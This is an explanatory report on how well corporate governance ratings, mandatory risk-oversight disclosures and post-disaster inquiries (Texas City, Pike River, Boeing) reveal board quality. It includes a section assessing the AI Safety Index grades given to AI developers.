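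GMI said that well-governed companies would earn better returns over time. ISS said its ratings could have helped some investors avoid huge losses at Enron and WorldCom, and The Corporate Library said it had identified both boards as likely to run into problems well before the companies collapsed. Correct warnings like these are weak evidence that ratings predict trouble unless we also know how many of the raters' warnings were false.

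ISS's method also risked overfitting. Anyone who runs 4,000 tests on facts unrelated to performance can expect about 200 to look significant at the usual 5% threshold. Weights chosen this way can fit past data well without predicting future performance. Daines and colleagues thought raters might have overfitted their models in this way, but had no direct evidence.

### The Stanford test

Daines and colleagues took the ratings that American companies held on 31 December 2005 and looked at what happened next. The study covered more than 15,000 ratings of 6,827 companies, according to Stanford GSB's *How Good Are Commercial Corporate Governance Ratings?* (2009). It followed five outcomes:

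- whether the company restated its accounts, meaning that it corrected revenue or expenses it had already reported (419 companies did);
- whether shareholders brought a class-action lawsuit against it within two years (191 cases);
- its operating profit as a share of its assets;
- its value relative to its assets, a measure known as Tobin's Q;
- its share returns over the next 21 months, adjusted for risk.

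The researchers ran most of the tests with and without controls. The controls for restatements included size, debt, cash flow, outside financing and acquisitions. For lawsuits, they were size, industry and how the shares had traded, and for profit and firm value, the previous year's figure. Controls help to isolate the effect of governance, but they can also remove part of it. If a good board keeps debt low, for example, controlling for debt leaves the benefit of low debt out of the board's estimated effect.

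The table shows where a better rating still went with a better outcome after these controls.

| Rating | Companies rated | Restatements | Lawsuits | Profit | Firm value | Share returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGR | 6,714 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| CGQ | 5,059 | No | No | No | No | No |
| GMI | 1,565 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The Corporate Library | 1,906 | No | No | No | No | Weakly |

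AGR predicted performance best. A rating one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between companies) was associated with a return on assets 2.6 percentage points higher, or 0.5 points after allowing for the previous year. It also went with share returns 0.29 percentage points a month higher, mainly because the worst-rated tenth of companies did badly. An investor could profit from a gap of that size if it lasted. However, AGR mostly rated a company's accounts and gave little information about its board.

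CGQ, perhaps the best-known rating, predicted almost nothing. Without controls, companies with higher CGQ scores actually faced more lawsuits.

ISS and The Corporate Library also scored the board separately. Neither firm's board score reliably predicted restatements or lawsuits. Companies with higher ISS board scores later had slightly lower share returns, by about 0.12 percentage points a month for each standard deviation increase in the score.

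The journal version, Daines, Gow and Larcker's *Rating the ratings* (2010), concluded that the rankings did not give shareholders useful information.

### Judging one company

Several of these associations were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. But with data on thousands of companies, researchers can detect an average difference between high and low scorers that is too small to help someone tell a single board from others.

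GMI's ratings had the strongest link with restatements. A score one standard deviation higher, or about 1.2 points out of 10, was associated with about one-third lower odds of a restatement. For an average company in the sample, that corresponds to a risk of roughly 5% instead of 7%.

Daines and colleagues also tried to predict which companies would restate. Of the 1,489 companies with a GMI rating and complete data, 108 did. A model that used only the financial control variables flagged 98 companies, of which 11 restated. With GMI added, the model flagged 240, of which 28 restated, and missed the other 80 companies that restated. It caught more of them mainly because it flagged more companies, and the share of correct flags rose only from 11% to 12%.

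Companies that restated were therefore about 1.7 times as likely to have been flagged as those that did not. A flag is a reason to look more closely, but almost nine in ten flagged companies had no restatement. A model that flagged no companies would have classified 93% of them correctly, compared with 80% for the model with GMI.

Overall accuracy is a harsh standard because it counts all errors equally, while an investor may mind a missed restatement much more than a false alarm. For lawsuits, adding AGR to the model caught nine more of the 191 sued companies but produced 28 more false alarms, so it would be worth using if missing a lawsuit is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. These figures probably overstate AGR's value, since the researchers fitted and tested the model on the same companies.

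### How little the raters agreed

CGQ and GMI scores had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The other five pairs of ratings had correlations close to zero. The board scores from ISS and The Corporate Library had a correlation of only 0.10. One was a ranking and the other had just three grades, which lowers the correlation somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a figure this low.

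ISS's scores could also be unstable. Its takeover-defence score had a correlation of only 0.25 with the same score a year later, compared with 0.94 for The Corporate Library's equivalent. Companies seldom change their takeover defences, so Daines and colleagues suspected that ISS had changed its model.

The Corporate Library objected that the raters were not trying to measure the same thing. In a reply published with The D&O Diary's *Governance Ratings* (2008), it said that its aim was to find weaknesses and that no single model of governance suits every company. According to Kellogg Insight's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance* (2010), the researchers answered that the raters used the same basic data and so were probably trying to measure something similar. Even if The Corporate Library is right, an investor who buys one rating gets one firm's idea of good governance, and another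 firm may rank the same boards quite differently.

### What the raters replied

GMI's chief executive, Howard Sherman, told Governance Intelligence that the study was too short at two years and covered only about a third of the companies GMI rated. The objection about coverage is weak, because the study was about American companies and GMI also rated foreign ones. But the objection about length is fair, because examiners were listing weaknesses in Silicon Valley Bank's risk management four years before it failed, and a two-year study that began then would have counted the bank as a success.

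Sherman also said that governance mainly affects what a company pays for capital, which the 2008 paper had not tested. The published version added the cost of debt, and its findings were no more favorable to the raters.

RiskMetrics' head of governance, Rich Leggett, said nobody had designed CGQ to predict anything. This is hard to reconcile with ISS's statements about Enron. If he is right, investors get a convenient summary of public facts but have no particular reason to believe that a high score means a better board.

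The Corporate Library argued that a low rating is a useful warning even if a high one is not very informative. The D&O Diary's writer, who used to insure directors against lawsuits, had similarly found that ratings worked best for spotting companies to avoid, though a company's size, industry and age predicted lawsuits better than governance did. Daines and colleagues had partly tested whether ratings are more useful at the extremes by comparing the best- and worst-rated companies, and their results for restatements and lawsuits barely changed.

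The best evidence in the raters' favour comes from a later study, *Do Corporate Governance Ratings Change Investor Expectations?* (Guest and Nerino, 2019). Guest and Nerino argue that profits and lawsuits have so many causes that a real effect of governance could go undetected, so they looked at share prices in the three days around 18,911 changes in ISS ratings between 2005 and 2016. Prices fell by an average of 1.14% around large downgrades, while upgrades had no clear effect. Daines and colleagues had found no reaction, and Guest and Nerino got the same result when they pooled upgrades with downgrades.

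Share prices fell even when ISS downgraded a company whose governance had not changed, so investors seem to have found ISS's own analysis informative. Guest and Nerino found no sign that the falls later reversed. But a price reaction measures what investors expect, and Guest and Nerino did not check whether the downgraded boards later missed more problems than other boards.

### Whether the finding still holds

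Three of the four ratings ended in 2010. RiskMetrics replaced CGQ with Governance Risk Indicators (GRId), which compared companies with best practice instead of with their peers, according to FW Cook's *RiskMetrics Group Releases Governance Risk Indicators (GRId) Tool* (2010). *Riskmetrics Group Introduces CGQ Successor*, by the law firm Cooley, reports that RiskMetrics also published the weight of each factor. GRId had no overall score, and companies no longer earned credit for sending directors on ISS's own courses. A former company secretary told Kellogg Insight that the Stanford study was the final reason CGQ was dropped.

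In 2013 ISS introduced QuickScore, which again rated each company relative to others with a single number, this time from 1 to 10.

Governance scores also reach investors as part of environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. The raters' methods and the rules for boards have both changed since 2005, so the 2005 results cannot show how well a current score predicts anything. But a score built from public filings still leaves out what directors learned and whether they acted on it. Daines and colleagues suggested that raters regularly publish how well their ratings predict later outcomes. When a rater has not done so, it is sensible to assume that its governance score is at best weakly associated with later trouble, too weakly to judge one board by.

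### Scorecards for AI developers

AI companies now receive grades too. The best-known example may be the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The latest edition, published in July 2026, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The Institute's staff gathered public documents and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best.

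For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other four, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, received an F.

Very little of the evidence behind these grades concerns boards. Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing. The fourth covers legal structure, such as whether a company must by law pursue a public benefit and who can appoint its directors. For six of the nine companies, the legal structure entry lists only that they are for-profit and, for Google DeepMind, that it belongs to Google.

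The Index also records the oversight arrangements in each developer's safety framework, the document in which the developer explains how it will manage severe risks. OpenAI's framework allows a board committee to reverse management's decisions, for instance, while Google DeepMind's names no board-level risk committee. These entries describe formal powers, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether the committee has ever reversed a decision or what management tells it.

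The whistleblowing scores are relevant to oversight because they bear on how concerns are escalated. The Institute checked whether staff can report senior executives through a separate channel, such as one leading to the board's audit committee. OpenAI and Google scored 10 out of 10 on this, and the other seven companies scored 0. But the Institute also gives a 0 when it finds no information, so some of the seven may have an undisclosed channel. All nine scored 0 for measuring whether their whistleblowing system works.

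The Institute acknowledges several of these limits. It cannot verify what companies say, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful, and it may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company answered the Institute's own survey, which rewards openness but is a little like ISS giving credit for ISS courses.

The Future of Life Institute publishes only the averages of its seven experts' scores and lets each expert decide how to weight the indicators, so readers cannot tell how far the experts agreed. The leading companies' overall scores have hardly changed since the Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out in December. Anthropic went from 2.67 to 2.66 out of a possible 4.3, and OpenAI from 2.31 to 2.28. This steadiness is reassuring about consistency, but it doesn't show that the scores predict anything,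 since CGQ ratings were also steady from year to year.

Other scorecards offer only a limited cross-check on the Index. The nonprofit SaferAI ranks companies' safety frameworks, and the website AI Lab Watch tracks what developers do to avert catastrophe. The Index borrows SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, and builds on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, so any agreement among the three about a company would be partly due to shared material.

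The Index's published method consists of choosing indicators and companies, collecting evidence and grading, with no step for comparing earlier grades with later events. Such a comparison would be difficult with nine companies and four editions since 2024, and partly circular because one of the six areas already counts past incidents and harms.

Broken promises would be easier to track than accidents. The 2026 edition reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four companies with the highest overall scores, have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if they came close to certain dangers. This does not show that the grades are worthless, because a company that never made a pledge cannot weaken one. The Institute could list every commitment now in force and count in later editions how many each company kept. If companies with good governance grades broke their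 commitments as often as the rest, readers would have a reason to discount the grades.

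## Mandatory disclosure of how boards oversee risk

Commercial raters can score only what companies publish. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides much of what listed companies must publish, and since 2010 it has required them to describe how their boards oversee risk.

### The 2009 rule

The SEC adopted the requirement on 16 December 2009 by four votes to one, and it took effect the following February, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2009). It was part of the SEC's *Proxy Disclosure Enhancements*, a package that also covered pay and directors' qualifications. Companies describe their board's oversight of risk in their proxy statement, the document they send to shareholders before the annual vote on directors.

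The financial crisis prompted the rule. Demek (2014), in *Examining the Effects of Varying Levels of Similar or Dissimilar Detail*, quotes the SEC's explanation that risk, and how well boards oversaw it, had played a role in the crisis, so investors needed to understand what boards were doing about risk.

Item 407(h) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure rules outside the accounts, requires a company to "disclose the extent of the board's role in the risk oversight of the registrant", for example by explaining how the board oversees risk, and to describe the effect on the board's leadership structure. The company must also say whether its chief executive chairs the board and explain why its leadership structure is appropriate. This wording was still in force in August 2026, according to the official online text, eCFR's *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance*.

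The SEC did not prescribe what boards should do or how much companies should write. Demek reports that some critics of the proposal expected companies to publish near-identical text that would be of no use to investors, while others feared that detailed descriptions would give investors a false sense of comfort.

If the imaginary ferry company were listed in New York, it could comply with either of these invented descriptions:

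- Generic: "The board is responsible for overseeing risk. It works closely with management to keep the company's risks under regular review and believes that its approach is appropriate."
- Specific: "The board is responsible for overseeing risk and has delegated the detailed work to its risk committee. The operations director leads risk management, assigns each major risk to a named manager, and reports to the board every quarter on the ten largest."

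Both statements could be true of a board that never heard about the fire pumps, but a shareholder who reads the second can at least ask who picks the ten risks.

### What companies write

Shaughnessy, who works for Labrador, a firm that advises on proxy statements, writes in *A Revamp of Risk Oversight Disclosures* that descriptions of risk oversight have "largely settled into a standard format". Most companies publish a matrix showing which committee oversees which risk, then describe their risk management programme. Morrison (2026), in *Risk Management & Oversight Disclosure*, reports Labrador's finding that 75% of the S&P 100 used a matrix or something similar in 2025, and 56% gave an overview of how they manage risk.

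Omissions from these disclosures are hard to interpret. In the first year of the rule, fewer than one in four S&P 500 proxy statements mentioned that the chief executive was involved in or responsible for risk management, according to Deloitte's *Less Than One in Four Proxy Disclosures From Standard & Poor's 500*. Almost every chief executive is involved in managing risk, so the other companies probably just didn't think to mention it.

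SEC staff sometimes ask companies for fuller descriptions, and they sent about three dozen letters doing so in 2022, according to *Staff Comments* (2023), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net. Among other things, they asked why a board would itself oversee a risk such as cybersecurity. In letters reproduced in Crowe's *SEC focuses on Item 407 board governance disclosure*, staff asked under what circumstances a company would let one person be both chair and chief executive. These questions are reasonable, but the answers would describe the board's structure and not what the board had learned about any risk.

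### Specific descriptions and private grades

Beasley, Branson and colleagues (2020), in *Are required SEC proxy disclosures about the board's role in risk oversight*, checked these descriptions against private grades from the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P). S&P grades companies' management and governance as strong, satisfactory, fair or weak. Its analysts typically visit the companies and can see agendas, minutes and internal risk reports. S&P gave the researchers its 2015 grades on condition that they kept each company's grade anonymous.

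The researchers took 81 companies from each of the top three grades, matched them by industry, and counted how many of 11 recommended practices each company mentioned in its proxy statement. Strong companies mentioned 4.62 on average, satisfactory companies 3.54 and fair companies 3.63. The ferry company's specific description mentions six, more than the average strong company.

The table shows the share of companies that mentioned some of these practices.

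| Practice mentioned | Strong | Satisfactory | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board is responsible for overseeing risk | 94% | 88% | 89% |
| The board receives a report on the top risks | 72% | 46% | 48% |
| It receives one at least once a year | 54% | 38% | 28% |
| Managers have their own risk committee | 28% | 14% | 11% |
| Particular managers are responsible for particular risks | 17% | 9% | 5% |
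| The board helps decide how much risk to take | 7% | 9% | 10% |

Strong companies were about 1.5 times as likely as fair ones to mention a report on the top risks. If a reader thought a company equally likely to be strong or fair, such a mention should raise their estimate of the chance that it is strong from 50% to about 60%. A statement that the board is responsible for risk would raise it only to 51%.

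Some of this difference may be due to size. The typical strong company had assets of about $31 billion, against $4 billion for the typical fair one, and large companies can afford risk committees and staff to describe their work. After the researchers allowed for size, debt and other measures of risk, each additional practice raised the odds that a company was strong rather than satisfactory by about 38%. But the number of practices did not reliably distinguish strong companies from fair ones, which should have been easier if disclosure tracked quality. The researchers suspected that the difference in size was hiding the effect. The link did appear in three industries where the companies were of similar size, but that comparison included only 11 companies in each grade.

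Longer descriptions were not associated with better S&P grades once the researchers accounted for the number of practices described. This supports the SEC staff's preference for specifics, though the S&P grade is an imperfect benchmark for boards. Eight of its 15 factors concern management, and only two concern the board's oversight of risk. S&P's analysts also read proxy statements, so the descriptions could have affected the grades, although an S&P representative told the researchers that the risk section had little influence. The sample left out companies graded weak because only seven had enough data, so the findings don't cover the boards that investors would most want to identify. The researchers also compared descriptions with grades from about the same time, and did not test whether companies with vague descriptions had more trouble later.

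Beasley, Goldman and colleagues (2020) found that companies whose proxy statements described more robust risk oversight had lower tax bills and less uncertainty about them. Careful boards may encourage safer tax planning, but good advisers might also improve both a company's tax planning and its proxy statement.

### Detail that persuades without informing

Demek tested the worry about false comfort in an experiment with 128 private investors. Each had an imaginary $5,000 to divide between two companies in the paper industry. Aspen Paper was a regional business with established customers, while Larch International operated in several countries and faced more risks. Both boards followed the same five practices. Demek varied only how concretely each company described them, for instance whether it defined duties, named positions and stated how often something happened.

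The investors put more money into Aspen than Larch when the two descriptions were equally detailed or Aspen's was more detailed. When only Larch's was detailed, they put more into Larch and had a higher opinion of how its board and managers handled risk. Two detailed descriptions were no more persuasive than two vague ones, so the effect came from having more detail than the other company.

These investors spent about ten minutes on the task and had little else to read. The detail was also slightly more informative than the study was designed to make it. Demek checked beforehand that students found about the same number of practices in both versions, but a board that gets a report every quarter differs from one that gets reports "regularly".

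The experiment and the S&P study are compatible. Well-run companies may have more to describe, but any company can pay someone to describe its arrangements more concretely. Fear of lawsuits discourages detail, as it does in written self-evaluations, but if investors reward detail, weaker companies have a reason to add it. The link that Beasley and colleagues found in 2015 may therefore not last.

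### What the descriptions leave out

Item 407 does require some specific facts about boards. A company must disclose how many times its board met, who sits on the main committees, and which directors attended fewer than 75% of their meetings. The audit committee must also state whether it has discussed the audited accounts with management and certain matters with the auditors. These disclosures are narrow, but anyone with access to the minutes could check them.

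The paragraph on risk requires nothing similar. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company was subject to it for years and could comply without disclosing that the board's risk committee had not met privately with the chief risk officer, or that the bank was over its own limit on interest-rate risk. A committee matrix would have shown that the risk committee existed, but neither of these problems.

A company can disclose that its board receives regular risk reports without saying who writes them or what they omit. Thomas Keusch, who researches boards' oversight of risk, wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that companies do not typically invite risk officers to board meetings.

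In 2023 the SEC adopted a more demanding rule for cybersecurity risks. Item 106 of Regulation S-K requires companies to describe how they manage these risks and how the board oversees them, including how directors are informed about them. A company therefore has to describe how a warning would be escalated to the board, but it does not have to disclose whether the last serious warning reached the board.

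No other risk has a standalone item like this, as business associations pointed out in a letter to the SEC described by LexBlog. Artificial intelligence therefore falls under the general rule. A company can add AI to its matrix to show shareholders which committee is responsible for it. Counting the companies that have done so would measure how many have assigned oversight of AI, not how many carry it out.

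### Pressure to cut the rules

The associations wanted the SEC to repeal Item 106 or narrow it considerably, partly because they thought the descriptions could create security risks. At least two SEC commissioners are sympathetic. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, ordered a full review of Regulation S-K in January 2026, arguing that it produces a great deal of immaterial information (Atkins, in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). In a speech that month, Commissioner Mark Uyeda suggested simplifying Item 106 (excerpted in Dunshee, *Reg S-K Modernization*, 2026). He said such requirements were probably "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices".

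The SEC's formal proposals have mostly concerned other rules:

- In May 2026 it proposed letting about 80% of public companies use the lighter requirements now reserved for smaller and newer ones, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026). Item 407's existing concessions to those companies do not cover risk oversight, so extending them would not by itself end the disclosure.
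- In June it proposed repealing its 2024 climate rules, which would have made companies disclose any board oversight of climate risk, as PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes to Scrap Corporate Climate Reporting Rules* explains. Those rules had never taken effect.
- In November it proposed simpler pay disclosures. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) lists six items of Regulation S-K for amendment, and neither 407 nor 106 is among them.

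Item 106 looks more vulnerable than Item 407(h), since Uyeda singled out its section on governance.

### Whether disclosure changes what boards do

Atkins and another senior official repeated the complaint about "regulation by shaming" in February, according to Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026). If they are right that disclosure pushes companies to change their practices, it has an effect even when investors learn nothing from it.

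For example, to write the specific description above, the ferry company's secretary would have to find out who leads risk management. If nobody did, the company would have to appoint someone or publish an embarrassingly vague description. A director approving a sentence about quarterly reports might notice that the board had not received the last one.

The change may also be superficial. Beasley and colleagues describe how a company could adopt the minimum that outsiders expect while its board takes no real interest in risk. Before 2010, boards published little about how they oversaw risk, so existing research has no baseline for determining whether superficial or real change is more common.

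### Provision 29 in the UK

Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, a board should declare whether its company's material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. This covers operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones. If any were not effective, the board should describe them and what it is doing about them. The provision applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, so companies whose financial year ends in December will make their first declarations in 2027.

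If a board declares that its material controls were effective on 31 December, the statement can turn out to be false, and the directors would then have to explain what they had relied on. A board that suspects a weakness therefore has a reason to test the control before making the declaration, or to admit the problem. Disclosing that a risk committee meets every quarter doesn't create the same incentive, because that statement remains true whatever goes wrong.

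Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of boards with sound controls declare them effective, but only 60% of boards with faulty controls do. The likelihood ratio of a favourable declaration is then about 1.6. A reader who thought the controls 50% likely to be sound would raise that estimate to about 61% after a favourable declaration and lower it to about 11% after an admission of weakness. If every company publishes a description of its committees, the fact that a company has published one has a ratio of exactly 1 and does not change the estimate. If boards found that wrong declarations had no consequences, nearly all of them would declare their controls effective, and the declaration would become almost as uninformative.

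The provision has other weaknesses. It applies on a comply-or-explain basis, and it does not require an outside auditor to check the declaration. Directors can also be sincerely mistaken, as Carillion's non-executives may have been. In the US, auditors of larger companies must give an opinion on controls over financial reporting, but the SEC's May 2026 proposal would end that requirement for companies in its new lighter category, which covers roughly 80% of public companies.

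Boards also decide themselves which controls are material. If the ferry company's directors included fire-safety tests, someone would have to look at the test results before the directors made the declaration, and a report that 95% of planned maintenance was complete would not be enough. If they listed only controls over cash, fuel contracts and the accounts, they could truthfully declare all of them effective while the pumps kept failing.

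## How inquiries judged boards after Texas City, Pike River and the Boeing crashes

A company decides what to publish about its board's oversight of risk, but investigators can read the board's papers and question the directors after a disaster. They usually begin with the physical cause, then ask who knew about it, whom they told and where the information stopped. The Post Office inquiry traced warnings about a computer system this way, as have investigators of industrial explosions and air crashes. These investigators have held directors to very different standards.

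### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, investigated the causes. After two more serious incidents at the refinery that summer, the agency urged BP's directors to commission an independent panel to review the company's safety culture and its oversight of safety at its five US refineries.

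BP formed and paid for the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, the former secretary of state James Baker. Its 11 members included chemical engineers, a trade union safety specialist and a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors. They visited the refineries, held public meetings nearby, interviewed staff and managers, read documents and met other companies. Technical consultants reviewed each refinery, and the panel surveyed the workforce about process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases.

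The survey and the visits gave the panel information that had not passed through BP's managers. The panel concluded that workers and managers communicated openly at the Cherry Point refinery and, for the most part, at Carson, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. Workers who don't trust their managers may never give them a warning to pass on to the board.

Even when a BP refinery raised warnings, they could fail to reach senior executives. Each refinery reported to the level above, which combined its figures with others. The formal reports that reached the head of refining and marketing no longer showed refineries separately, so an acceptable average could hide one dangerous plant.

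BP's board had a committee that monitored safety, and management sent it a report every year from 1999 to 2005. The panel found that the directors had relied on what managers presented to them, and that there was a "substantial gulf" between how well BP was managing process safety and how well the company thought it was. The directors had not ensured that managers put an effective system in place. The verdict was fairly gentle, partly because BP had instructed the panel in its terms of reference not to assign blame. The panel measured BP against a standard of excellence rather than legal compliance, and many other companies would also have failed it.

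The U.S. Chemical Safety Board was harsher, concluding in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) that BP's chief executive and board "did not exercise effective safety oversight". BP executives had told the Texas City refinery to cut its 2005 budget by a further 25%, although it had had three major accidents in 2004. The agency noted that no director had a background in refinery operations or process safety, and asked BP to appoint one who did.

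Neither investigation after the Texas City explosion settled exactly what the directors knew. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said that executives and the board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" safety audits and risk information, according to Claims Journal (2007). The Baker Panel had used similar wording, but only about executives. A board that never received the audits needs better reporting, but one that received them and did nothing may need new directors.

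BP also conducted its own investigation of the accident. Its investigators found a broken safety culture but traced it no higher than the refinery's managers, as EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* points out. The Baker Panel went as far as the board even though BP was paying for it too, so the source of the money did not determine how far up the company an inquiry went. BP had asked the panel to examine corporate oversight, and most of the panel's members had reputations that did not depend on BP.

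### How injury rates misled directors

Before the explosion, BP judged process safety at its US refineries mainly by injury rates. The Baker Panel found that BP mistook their improvement for a sign that it had its process risks under control.

Most workplace injuries come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Better footwear and driving rules can prevent many of them, but won't fix a corroded pipe or a faulty alarm. Injuries also happen often enough to show a trend, whereas major explosions are too rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refinery cuts its injuries from 20 a year to 10 but also postpones inspections, raising the chance of a major explosion from 2% a year to 10%. The directors will see injuries halve, and in nine years out of ten there will be no explosion to make them doubt that the refinery has become safer.

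A board can learn more from measures of the equipment and procedures that prevent a disaster. In a coal mine, for example, directors could ask how often methane rose to a dangerous level and whether staff had tested the gas sensors on time. The sensor testing record is a leading indicator, because it can reveal a weakness before anything goes wrong. At a ferry company, directors could ask how many fire pumps failed their last test.

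Collecting such figures is not enough. BP tracked some data relevant to process safety, but according to the panel it apparently did not understand or accept what they indicated about the risk of a major accident.

### BP's independent expert and Deepwater Horizon

The Baker Panel recommended that BP's board engage an independent monitor for at least five years to report to it annually on whether the company was carrying out the panel's recommendations. In 2007 BP appointed L. Duane Wilson, a retired vice president of the oil company ConocoPhillips, who knew the recommendations well because he had served on the panel.

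On 20 April 2010, while Wilson was still in the job, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion and fire killed 11 people, and oil flowed into the sea for almost three months.

Wilson's job covered the five US refineries. The well belonged to a different part of BP, which was drilling it from a rig owned by another company, Transocean. The disaster is therefore weak evidence about the quality of Wilson's reports, but it reveals a problem with how BP used outside expertise. The board had an independent expert for refining, where the previous disaster had happened, but no equivalent for drilling.

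BP's directors had reason to ask whether the lessons of Texas City had reached the people drilling wells. The panel had warned that BP never fully applied the lessons of the 2000 accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland to its American refineries.

By the time of the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, BP had apparently still not learned at least one lesson from Texas City, that a low injury rate does not mean a low risk of a major accident. On the day of the blowout, BP and Transocean executives were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that cost working time. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who later studied the visit, found that the executives concentrated on everyday hazards such as slips and falls while the crew struggled to interpret a pressure test on the well.

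BP added Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had served on the Baker Panel, to its board that November. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board now counts all 12 of its Texas City recommendations to BP as successfully closed, including four addressed to BP's board. Closing a recommendation means the agency is satisfied with BP's response to it, not that the agency has assessed how well the directors oversee the rest of the company.

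### Pike River

An explosion at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand killed 29 men on 19 November 2010. Two months earlier, the company had told the stock exchange that it had "a strong safety culture" and that a board committee on health, safety and the environment received reports on the company's main risks. The committee had not met for most of a year.

The government set up the Pike River Royal Commission, which collected the board's papers, prepared schedules of dangerous incidents and questioned the chair, John Dow, about them. The former chief executive, Gordon Ward, had moved to Australia, where the commission could not compel him to give evidence, and he refused to do so. The commission's report, *Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy* (2012), compares the directors' conduct with guidance available to them at the time, which is fairer than using a standard invented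 after the event. That guidance included advice from New Zealand's Institute of Directors and the British safety regulator.

Pike River's board met monthly and received a report from the mine that partly covered safety. John Dow, the board's chairman, thought the information was good. It consisted mainly of injury rates and time lost through accidents, and the commission found no sign that directors received anything showing whether the ventilation and gas monitoring worked. The board's safety committee was supposed to meet every six months, but by the time of the explosion it had not held a meeting of its own for 13 months and had none scheduled for 2011. Dow said the whole board had been taking more interest in safety. Directors did question the mine's new general manager about safety systems on 15 November 2010, four days before the explosion.

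Two outside reports could have alerted them earlier:

- Hawcroft, a firm that assesses mines for insurers, surveyed Pike River in 2010. It rated a methane explosion as "possible" and repeated its advice from the year before that the company carry out a broad risk assessment. Dow knew of the survey but had not read it, and nobody had briefed the board on it.
- David Stewart, a mining consultant, visited the mine eight times between February and April 2010 and identified serious problems with systems critical to safety. Dow later asked him how the work had gone but did not ask for his reports.

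Dow, the chair, had helped bring about the second of these reviews. In August 2009 a professional colleague told him of concerns about training and culture at the mine. Dow discussed them with Stewart, who suggested checking whether the mine complied with the law, and Dow referred him to a senior manager. Dow had acted on the warning, but he left the results to the managers whose work Stewart was checking.

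Dow regarded these as operational matters. He compared the division between the board and management to that between "church and state", and said worried managers could have approached him, for instance at company dinners or barbecues. The Post Office's directors had made a similar distinction. The Pike River board's safety committee did recommend independent audits of the safety systems, but accepted management's view that the audits should wait until the systems were established.

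The commission showed Dow records that methane had exceeded 5% of the air, roughly the level at which it becomes explosive, six times within five days in October 2010. According to Barrett, in *'Horrified' Pike chairman admits failures*, Dow had not known about these readings or about workers bypassing safety devices, and had expected managers to report such things. Barrett writes that Dow acknowledged that the reporting system had failed, but the commission records that he denied the systems had failed and conceded only that many dangerous incidents never reached the board. Such differences are a reason to rely on documents more than on testimony.

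The Pike River Royal Commission also noted that none of the directors appeared to have experience of underground coal mining. Dow had spent his career in metal mines. Someone who knew coal mining might have recognised that injury rates were a poor measure of the danger from methane.

The commission concluded that Dow assumed things were under control unless someone told him otherwise, and that this attitude, combined with the executives' approach, exposed the miners to danger. At the time, the law placed no specific duty on individual directors to ensure workers' safety. New Zealand's Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 now requires directors to exercise due diligence, which includes taking reasonable steps to verify that the company has safety processes and uses them. The Forum's *Pike River Lessons for directors and senior leaders* (2013) reports that a lawyer for the miners' families had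 described Pike's systems as world-class on paper but never properly used.

### Boeing in 2021

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Software that Boeing had added to the aircraft repeatedly pushed their noses down. Shareholders used their inspection right under Delaware law to obtain board records, then sued the directors on the company's behalf.

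The shareholders who sued Boeing's directors had to meet a demanding test, named after a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark. Directors are liable for failures of oversight only if they acted in bad faith, so incompetence and even gross negligence are not enough. The two main forms of bad faith are making no attempt to set up a system for reporting and control, and setting one up but then consciously failing to monitor it.

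Judge Morgan Zurn let most of the case go ahead in September 2021. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), she ruled the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warning signs between the crashes. They alleged that no committee was responsible for airplane safety, that safety was not a regular item at board meetings and that managers had no set procedure for reporting on it.

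Much of this case was based on gaps in the records. Boeing had to hand over board documents about its oversight of safety. The minutes should have recorded any regular discussions of safety by the directors. They recorded none, so the judge could infer that none had taken place.

That inference was provisional, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at this stage generally has to assume that specific factual allegations are true and draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour. The directors stressed in *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that the judge had ruled on a partial record, and said they were confident about what the full one would show. No court examined the full record, because the two sides agreed two months later to settle. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and Boeing promised to reform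 its governance. The ruling established only that the shareholders had a case worth hearing, although it is often cited as proof that Boeing's board neglected safety.

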